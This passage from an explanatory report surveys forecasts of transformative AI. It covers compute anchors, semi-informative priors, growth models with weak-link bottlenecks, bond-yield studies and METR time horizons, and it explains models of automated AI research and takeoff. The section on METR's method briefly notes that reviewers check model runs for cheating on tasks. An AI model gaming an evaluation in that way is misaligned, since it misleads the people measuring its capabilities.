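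Halving that remaining error doubles the amount of text a judge needs to tell the AI's text from human text. The amount an ideal judge needs can be calculated, but people are worse at the task, so the forecasting model multiplies it by a "slowdown factor" with a median of 53. If an ideal judge needed 100 tokens (word fragments), a trained person would need about 5,300, roughly the length of a scientific paper. If an expert can't distinguish an AI's papers from a scientist's, the AI must be about as competent as the scientist, and the scaling law gives the computation needed to train it.

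This reasoning gives only an upper bound on the computing power required, because an AI could do excellent science in a style clearly different from a human's. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* adjusts for this by reducing the distance between each requirement and 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of its original size, so 10³² becomes 10³⁰. It then projects spending, chips and algorithms much as Cotra did, but with faster growth. The model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029.

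That date is closer to current forecasts than Cotra's, but the estimate's inputs are from 2023, when the largest training run had used about 10²⁵ FLOP. Training Grok 4 used 50 times as much. The slowdown factor came from an internal poll, and the scaling law describes internet text, not scientific work. When Barnett introduced the idea in *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, he thought it would most likely be useless for forecasting, although he expected existing models to be even worse.

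### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, instead estimated the chance of developing AGI from how long researchers had already tried and failed. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

The simplest rule of this kind is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 1/(N + 2) after N failures and no successes. Counting from 1956, when AI research began, there had been 65 failed years by 2021, which gives 1/67, or 1.5%, for the following year. But the rule would also have given researchers in 1956 an absurdly high 50% chance of success in their first year.

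Davidson therefore chose a lower starting probability, based on the record of other ambitious technologies and of mathematical conjectures. He also added a number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly to hold on to that starting probability. If it is p and there are v virtual successes, the chance after n failures is:

v ÷ (v/p + n)

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which the initial chance of success per trial is 1/100. With one virtual success, 100 failures reduce that chance to 1/(100 + 100) = 1/200. With ten virtual successes, the same failures reduce it only to 10/(1,000 + 100) = 1/110. Davidson mostly used one virtual success.

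The result depends on what counts as an attempt. If each calendar year is one attempt, Davidson's central estimate is a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. A starting probability of 1/300 gives about that figure, because the chance for 2021 is 1/365 and the chances for the 16 years to 2036 add up to 4.2%. The estimate rises to 8% if an attempt is a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have done, and to 15% if it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI. Davidson weighted the three equally and, after some refinements, settled on 8% by 2036. His full distribution gives a 20% chance by 2100.

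Davidson's median, which is later than 2100, is unreliable as a current forecast because his rule ignores what AI can do. It counts a year in which AI learns to do a day's programming as a failure, the same as a year without progress. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI was still far from AGI. Now that AI is much more capable, the omission probably makes them too low. The rule is still a reasonable starting point for somebody who knows nothing else about AI.

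### Objections and replies

An obvious objection to the compute models is that they guess how much compute transformative AI would require. Epoch AI notes that Cotra's estimates run from about 10²⁴ FLOP at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor, and *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* calls the resulting distribution relatively uninformative. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a narrower estimate, centred on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, but its standard deviation is still about three orders of magnitude.

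The reply is that when growth is fast, even large errors in the estimated requirement shift the date by only a few years. If computation grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold a year, an error of a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by 2.6 years, compared with 7.7 years at Cotra's slower rates. The retrospective on her model adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor hardly changes the result. This reply is good for errors of a few orders of magnitude, but much weaker if the true requirement is near the evolution anchor, because fast growth would then have to continue for much longer.

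Critics also doubt that the brain is the right basis for comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Cotra's own comparisons show that the link between brains and machines is loose. She estimated that the AI models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, a claim that is hard to test. AlphaStar played a complex strategy game very well, even though its training used less computation than evolution performed in one second.

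*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that no such new approach had appeared by 2026 and that AI has kept improving fairly predictably with scale. Barnett's central estimate, 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, doesn't rely on the brain and also overlaps with Cotra's middle anchors. The overlap is only modest support, since a range that wide could easily overlap by chance. But if the brain is a poor guide because machines can reach the same ability with less computing power, the models' dates are too late.

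The hardest objection to answer is that spending can't keep growing at this rate. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, while chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar. Together these account for the fivefold annual growth in computation, most of which comes from spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing was running at nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026 and growing fourfold annually. Three more years of that growth would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year, or roughly 8% of the US economy.

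Chip supply could slow growth sooner. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training computation. Developers can make up the difference for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Once they can't increase their share any further, training computation could grow no faster than chip supply.

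Cotra's model and the Direct Approach both cap spending as a share of the economy, so neither assumes that spending grows forever. A slowdown in spending would delay arrival but not rule it out. If computation grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, closing a gap of 6 orders of magnitude would take 6.9 years instead of 5.1. If spending stopped growing and only chips and algorithms improved, it would take 9.2 years, or longer if algorithmic gains shrank too.

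## Estimating economic transformation from automation and growth

The compute models estimate when a developer could afford to train a transformative system. Growth models describe what happens afterwards, as machines take over more of the work and output rises, so most of them estimate when an economic effect will occur, such as growth reaching 10% a year. Companies instead forecast when AI will have a given capability, which can exist for some time before its effects appear in GDP.

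### Tasks and bottlenecks

Economists usually model automation by treating production as a list of tasks. A firm can do each task with labour or with capital, such as machines and software, and it picks whichever is cheaper. Automation is the switch from labour to capital on a task.

Suppose 90% of an economy's work becomes ten times faster and the economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine. Output that used to take one hour of work now takes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 hours, so total output rises about 5.3 times. Even if the faster work took no time, output could rise at most tenfold, because the other 10% would still take 0.1 hours. These figures also assume that people move to the slow tasks. If everybody stayed in their old job, total output would not rise at all, because the slow tasks would still get done at the old rate.

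Tasks are rarely needed in exactly fixed proportions. The constant-elasticity production function allows for this:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i and αᵢ is that task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ = 0, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays limited even if the supply of some tasks is unlimited. When σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of even one task makes output unlimited.

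In the example, raising σ from 0 to 0.5 increases the output gain from 5.3-fold to 6.8-fold, and σ = 1 gives 7.9-fold. The differences are much bigger if the 90% becomes a thousand times faster. Output then rises 9.9-fold at σ = 0, 61-fold at σ = 0.5 and about 500-fold at σ = 1. The elasticity therefore matters most in the scenarios AI companies describe.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use σ = 0.3 and call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". To see how much these tasks matter, they calculate that output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) if AI became infinitely productive at everything in a share s of GDP. They put software at 2% of GDP and cognitive labour, or work that can be done remotely at a computer, at a third.

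| Elasticity σ | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which amounts to the harsh assumption that the displaced office workers produce nothing. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. Even that is only about as much as twenty years of ordinary growth at 2% a year.

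### Models in which growth speeds up AI

Tom Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model (2023) adds a model of the economy to Cotra's framework. Its inputs include the effective compute needed for AI that can do every cognitive task, how much less the easier tasks require, and how quickly investors raise their spending. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks. This raises output, which funds more chips. It also speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so each dollar buys more effective compute.

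Research in the model follows semi-endogenous growth theory, in which new ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. Steady progress then requires ever more research effort, and AI can supply it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives the model's median date for transformative AI as 2043. It also cites Davidson for the prediction that automating all tasks could raise growth to 30% a year or more, at which output doubles in under three years. Davidson's median for the takeoff, from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, was about three years.

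Davidson's estimate of 2043 is more like a company forecast than most growth-model results are, because it is for when AI reaches a certain capability. It is also sensitive to its inputs. A rerun with newer growth rates gave 2030.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a similar loop with three modules. The first converts investment in chips, data centres and research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into automation by widening the range of tasks AI can do and by adding more "digital workers" to each task. The third calculates output from AI, human labour and other capital, and returns part of it to the first module as investment.

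Several factors can slow this loop. Building chip factories or data centres faster costs more, energy supply limits computing, and users can add a fixed resource such as land. Users can also choose whether workers whose tasks AI takes over move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force permanently. As in the car example, that choice can matter a great deal when tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

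*GATE* is a simulator whose dates depend on the settings a user chooses, so it has no single median to compare with Anthropic's. Its basic version assumes a planner who knows how AI will develop and invests whatever maximises the long-run value of consumption. Real investors don't know whether more computing power will pay off, and they don't capture all the benefits of their research. Epoch AI expects both problems to reduce investment, and offers an optional setting for each. Without these settings, the model probably gives dates that are too early. It also leaves out shortages of training data, which makes its dates earlier still, and productivity growth unrelated to AI, which makes its total growth too low.

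### Models with modest effects

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy and cut their cost by an average of 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 0.66% in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year instead, according to Jones and Tonetti.

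This tenfold difference comes almost entirely from how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each. The elasticity hardly matters for small improvements. With Acemoglu's average saving, AI would have to affect nearly half the economy within ten years to produce the higher figure. His estimate also has no feedback from output to better AI, so it can't produce an acceleration whatever the inputs.

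Jones and Tonetti do include that feedback. In their model, automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines enough to automate more tasks. In one of the two versions they ran, machines keep improving as they have across American private business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth.

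If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, economic growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. This result comes from equations that don't limit growth once machines can do every essential task, and it isn't a realistic forecast.

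The paper is preliminary, and its numbers have changed. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) quotes an earlier version's estimate that output would be only 4% higher by 2040. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, a July 2026 blog post, gives 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario.

The historical data are also less reliable than the equations. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If tasks were actually automated half as fast, the estimated minimum gap between how quickly machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

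Jones has another reason for expecting slow change that doesn't depend on those data. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed near 2% a year throughout. Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The history of computing is weaker evidence for slow change if AI can make that decision too.

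### Where the models part

The optimistic and cautious models are more similar than their results. Both can produce explosive growth if AI automates everything, and both allow for bottlenecks while some tasks still need humans. They differ mainly in their equations for how quickly AI takes over those tasks.

In *GATE*, the pace of automation depends on effective compute, which has been growing several-fold a year. Jones and Tonetti base the pace on past automation. In private business, the share of tasks that people do has shrunk by 1.7% a year, which halves it about every 41 years. In the computer industry, it has shrunk by about 4% a year, which halves it about every 17 years. If half of the remaining human work is cognitive, and firms hand all of it to AI within three years of getting powerful AI, the human share would have to shrink by about 23% a year, more than five times as fast as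 in the computer industry.

The elasticity comes second, although it decides how much patience the forecast requires. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the whole feedback loop by a number, Φ, which is approximately:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ yearly output growth

Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if Φ is above 1. With people improving by 0.5% a year, output growing by 3% and σ = 0.3, the private-business rate of automation gives a Φ of about 1 (0.95 in the full model), and the computer rate gives about 2. Raising σ to 0.5 would lift the private-business figure to 1.3. A modest change in σ, which economists find hard to measure, can therefore turn steady growth into explosive growth, though the explosion may be very slow.

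Long-run growth depends heavily on whether AI can ever do the last few per cent of tasks, but the data won't soon show whether it can. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Yet in the private-business version of the model, this path is indistinguishable from the full-automation path for the next 75 years.

Coey attributes the divide between economists and AI researchers largely to weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* puts more emphasis on speed, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. The evidence favours Jones's view that bottlenecks exist, since computers have improved greatly with little effect on growth. That history is weaker evidence about speed, because no earlier technology could take over new cognitive tasks as generally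 as current AI does.

| Model | What it dates or measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | AI can do all cognitive tasks | Median of 2043 |
| *GATE* | Share of tasks automated, and output | Depends on the user's settings |
| Acemoglu (2024) | Productivity growth over ten years | Less than 0.1 points a year from AI |
| Jones and Tonetti, private-business pace | Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
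| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | Economic growth | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |

Only Davidson's date can be compared with a company's without first estimating how long the economy takes to respond. Anthropic's forecast is compatible with the last row of the table, because powerful AI could exist in 2027 and growth could still take until about 2040 to reach 10%.

### What interest rates suggest

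Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be a useful check on both kinds of forecast. Chow and colleagues propose looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. The simplest version of this argument is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

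In the formula r = ρ + θg, r is the real interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer consumption now to consumption later, g is expected growth in consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ = 1 and ρ = 1%, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, while expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Fear of extinction also raises rates by increasing ρ, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money.

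Chow and colleagues' forecast also concerns an effect of AI, either economic growth above 30% a year or human extinction.

In data from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, real rates typically rose by about half a point when forecasters raised their ten-year growth expectations by one point. Estimates of this effect, θ, ranged from 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53. At that average, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would add about 4 points to real rates, rather than the 8 points it would add if θ were 1. Expected growth also explained only a small part of the variation in rates, at most 27% in any regression, so other influences on rates could hide a modest change in beliefs about AI.

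In their original January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

Low interest rates are weaker evidence against transformative AI than the Ramsey rule suggests, because investors may be unsure whether it will arrive. Suppose they see a 20% chance that AI will make money worthless to them within 30 years, either by killing everybody or by making everybody rich. A 30-year bond then loses 20% of its value, and its yield, the yearly return to a buyer, rises by only about 0.7 percentage points (−ln 0.8 ÷ 30). At a 50% chance, the yield rises by 2.3 points. A 50% chance within ten years would raise a ten-year yield by 6.9 points, which would be easy to notice. Low rates are therefore better evidence against a high probability of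 transformation soon than against a moderate probability of it within a few decades.

### Objections to the method

The market might also fail to reflect what informed investors believe. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to the 2023 post, argues that nobody can get rich by betting on short timelines. (The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, holds that prices already contain all available information.) The bet ties up an investor's money until the money no longer matters. A sensible investor would just spend more now, but one person's extra spending can't move government bond prices. This argument is convincing for a bet that pays only after the transformation, but less so if other investors gradually come to agree, because bond prices would then fall early enough for somebody to enjoy the profit.

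Growth may not make people want to save less, either. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Relatedly, Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if AI creates attractive new goods, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich people become, and they would keep saving. Rates also needn't rise if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, though neither exception applies when people expect extinction.

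Models of transformative AI differ on whether expecting it would raise or lower interest rates. In Maresca (2025), households compete for wealth ahead of transformative AI, and their changing beliefs could push rates up well before any breakthrough. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes a 2026 model by Maresca in which AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. People who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so rates can fall while the economy grows faster.

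### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied how yields on US government bonds changed around the release of new AI models. Their sample has 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. They measured yields over windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side of each release, partly because outside testers often get a model early.

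Bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted for about six weeks after the release. To see whether this could be chance, the two economists repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates. After they corrected for the number of bonds tested, the probability of a result this extreme was about 4% with the shorter window and 13% with the longer one. An earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields, so the pattern holds in a much larger sample.

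They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Its median date for general AI moved earlier after 17 releases and later after 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group and showed no reliable change around the second. The result held when they dropped any single release, and at longer maturities it remained after controlling for other economic news. This makes coincidence less likely, but the fall in yields is puzzling because faster progress should have raised them under the Ramsey rule.

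Taken literally, a standard version of the theory implies that investors lowered the yearly consumption growth they expected by 0.049 percentage points per release, or almost 1.5 points over the 30 releases. Alternatively, it could mean that they became less worried about extinction or less hopeful about a world of plenty. Andrews and Farboodi consider these changes surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

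Other explanations for the falling yields are consistent with rising growth expectations. AI could enrich wealthy households that save most of what they gain, and some of those savings would go into bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so falling yields need not be bad news for AI optimists. This second explanation gets little support from the price of insurance against a US default, in which Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern around the releases.

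The type of AI model released may also matter. In Björkegren (2025), *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This difference is hard to explain if markets respond only to the speed of AI progress.

Long-term real rates have risen since 2020, but news around AI releases doesn't explain the rise. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimate that the natural rate, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had faded, rose by about one percentage point. Its changes in the three days around each AI release add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Growing expectations of transformative AI could still have raised rates gradually between releases, which this method would miss.

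Officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Governor Michael Barr modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, and expects AI to increase demand for capital. The Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that AI will hold down inflation, which would let the central bank keep rates lower.

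Because the sign of the effect is disputed, the bond studies can't establish an arrival date. They suggest that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, but that is compatible with almost any date in the growth models. Steady bond yields wouldn't refute a company's forecast either. If powerful AI arrived in 2027 but consumption barely changed before 2037, investors who foresaw both would have little reason to demand a higher ten-year yield now.

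## Estimating when coding and AI research will be automated

Models of research automation are easier to compare with company forecasts than growth models are, because they estimate when AI will gain a specific ability. The superhuman AI researcher, for instance, is similar to both OpenAI's automated AI researcher and Clark's AI that can train its own successor. To forecast its arrival, researchers need a measure of how well AI already does research work, and many started with METR's time horizons.

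### How METR measures a time horizon

To find out how long its tasks take people, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. An AI model then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve to the results to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

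A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have been growing faster over time. The first three rows of the table are estimates from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last is from Kinniment and colleagues.

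| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 210 days | 3.3× |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5× |
| As of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× |

METR also changed its tests in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the new estimates showed faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the change, put growth at about tenfold a year and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means roughly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not come by November.

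Even with 31 long tasks, the measurements became very noisy as the best models began to solve most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the current rate. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

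The November report uses harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, the longest time horizon of any public model is 27 hours. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, so it has doubled 4.75 times in 20 months, or once every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than the fitted trend, though the two horizons are hard to compare because the tasks changed.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Raising time horizons from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than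 raising them from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the older part of the trend a poor guide to the future, but it shouldn't much affect comparisons between recent models, whose horizons are all well above 30 minutes.

A more serious limitation is that tasks with checkable answers leave out much of what researchers do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but the time horizon is still better evidence about the automated coder than about an AI that has to decide what to study.

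Ordinary work inside AI companies also seems to be harder for AI than METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons grew equally fast, the horizon on real work would trail the horizon on the tests by 18 months. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly than METR's, which would mean the lag is increasing.

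### Turning a horizon into a date

A simple extrapolation needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and a required horizon. The requirements below are for 80% reliability, so the starting point has to be too. Redwood Research's earlier figures of 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80% suggest dividing by about five, which turns 27 hours into 5. Counting a year as 2,000 working hours and keeping the doubling time at 3.6 months gives these dates:

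| Required horizon | Who has used it | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | June 2029 |
| 3 years | Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | December 2029 |
| 125 years | Lifland, December 2025 | July 2031 |

Raising the requirement 125-fold delays the date by only about two years, because it adds seven doublings. The table assumes a constant doubling time, and that assumption is a bigger source of uncertainty than the requirement. Kokotajlo's median in April was mid-2028, about a year earlier than the date in the first row, partly because he expects the doublings to get faster.

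The 125-year requirement is longer than any engineer's career because METR's tasks are cleaner than work at a real company, where an engineer has to deal with colleagues, old code and unclear goals. A reader of the model's documentation argued that the requirement was still too high, because METR had given AI models only basic tools and better ones would let them handle longer projects. AI Futures Project replied that lowering the requirement a bit would be reasonable, but that METR had since tried other sets of tools and become more confident in its results.

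### The AI Futures Model

The main model from AI Futures Project, published in December 2025, has three stages. In the first, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks as effective compute grows, which speeds up experiments and therefore the growth of effective compute. This stage ends with the automated coder.

The next stage concerns research taste, which is skill at choosing a research direction, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Researchers with better taste make more progress from the same number of experiments. The stage ends when AI reaches the level of a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all of a project's coding and has the judgement of a top human team.

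In the model's last stage, AI runs the research, and each improvement produces an AI with better research taste, which finds the next improvement sooner. Progress still slows if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. Otherwise, the model projects that AI will reach superintelligence, meaning it will be much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

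The model includes the bottlenecks that economists call weak links. Its elasticity of substitution between coding tasks is about 0.33, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Labour and computing power replace each other much more easily, with an elasticity of about 0.87.

AI Futures Project says that its new model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous one did, largely because the project now assumes that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. Differences between its forecasts from before and after December 2025 therefore partly reflect this change in method.

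How long the later stages take depends mostly on how fast AI improves at research taste. Kokotajlo set the parameter for this to 3.0, and Lifland set it to 2.1. Explaining their differences on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland calls it by far the most important parameter for the speed of takeoff, the period from the automated coder to superintelligence. Takeoff lasts 1 year with Kokotajlo's inputs, and changing only this parameter to Lifland's value lengthens it to 1.75 years.

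### Three ways to set the coding threshold

The December model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe this method as serviceable but very weak. They don't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their August revision keeps it as one of three methods, alongside coding uplift and revenue. Each forecaster chooses a weight for each method, and the model mixes the results.

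Coding uplift is the forecasters' preferred measure. They enter the present uplift and how long (uplift − 1) takes to double, and the model calculates how much effective compute AI needs before it can do all of the coding. The required uplift is clearer than the required time horizon, because an AI that can replace all the engineers must by definition provide a very large speedup. But present uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon.

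The revenue method assumes that AI companies earn more as their models improve. It measures quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and has lately risen by about 15 points a year. Each 15-point rise has coincided with a tenfold increase in the leading developer's annual revenue. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon, so they assume revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess the leading developer's annual revenue when the automated coder arrives. If that revenue were $50 billion now and the guess were $1 trillion, sixfold annual growth would bring it to that level in 20 months.

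That guess has little support. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and neither indicates whether AI can replace an engineer. The method is still useful because revenue is easy to observe and customers have reason not to pay for AI that doesn't help them.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him roughly the same date, even though he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three methods rely on the same projection of effective compute, so an error in that projection would shift all three dates. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have unknowingly chosen inputs to fit their existing views.

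The revision also changed how takeoff is modeled. A better algorithm doesn't improve a company's AI until the company trains a model with it, and training takes time. Earlier versions left out that delay. The August version simulates the leading company's training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

Even with three methods, the forecasters adjusted the model's results. Brendan Halstead's inputs produced a 70% chance of the automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case real research has delays that the equations omit. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier to account for how fast events were progressing relative to *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put that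 progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

### The uplift calculation

The small uplift model that gives May 2028 with Kokotajlo's inputs comes down to one formula:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

It uses (uplift − 1) because an uplift of 1 means AI provides no speedup. The table shows how the date changes with the present uplift and the doubling time, counting from August 2026 with the required uplift fixed at 20.

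| Present uplift | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | April 2030 | April 2029 |
| 1.2 | May 2029 | August 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | June 2027 |

The required uplift matters less. It is typically 32 in the full model, because that model doesn't account for AI being worth using even on some coding tasks it does less efficiently than people. Using 32 instead of 20 delays Kokotajlo's date by less than four months.

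The doubling times come from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That takes (uplift − 1) from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold rise, or one doubling about every two months. Part of the jump came from a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think progress has been slower. (METR's time horizons also double every 3.6 months, but that is a coincidence.)

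If staff exaggerate by always reporting three times the true value of (uplift − 1), the estimated doubling time is still right and only the starting point is wrong. A reported uplift of 4 then means a true uplift of 2, which at five months per doubling delays the forecast arrival of the automated coder by about eight months. If the exaggeration has grown over time, the estimated doubling time is wrong too.

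### Why estimates of uplift run from 1.04 to 4

Estimates of current uplift differ enough to move the date by more than two and a half years. At the low end, METR compared how fast developers worked with and without AI and found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. At the high end, respondents to Anthropic's April 2026 survey gave an average answer of 4. This is a geometric mean, which is less affected by a few very large answers than an ordinary average.

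Both figures are probably biased, in opposite directions. METR thinks its own is too low, because developers who found AI very useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's relies on employees' reports of their own speedup. People are poor judges of how long a job would have taken them without AI, and these employees were also assessing a product they build.

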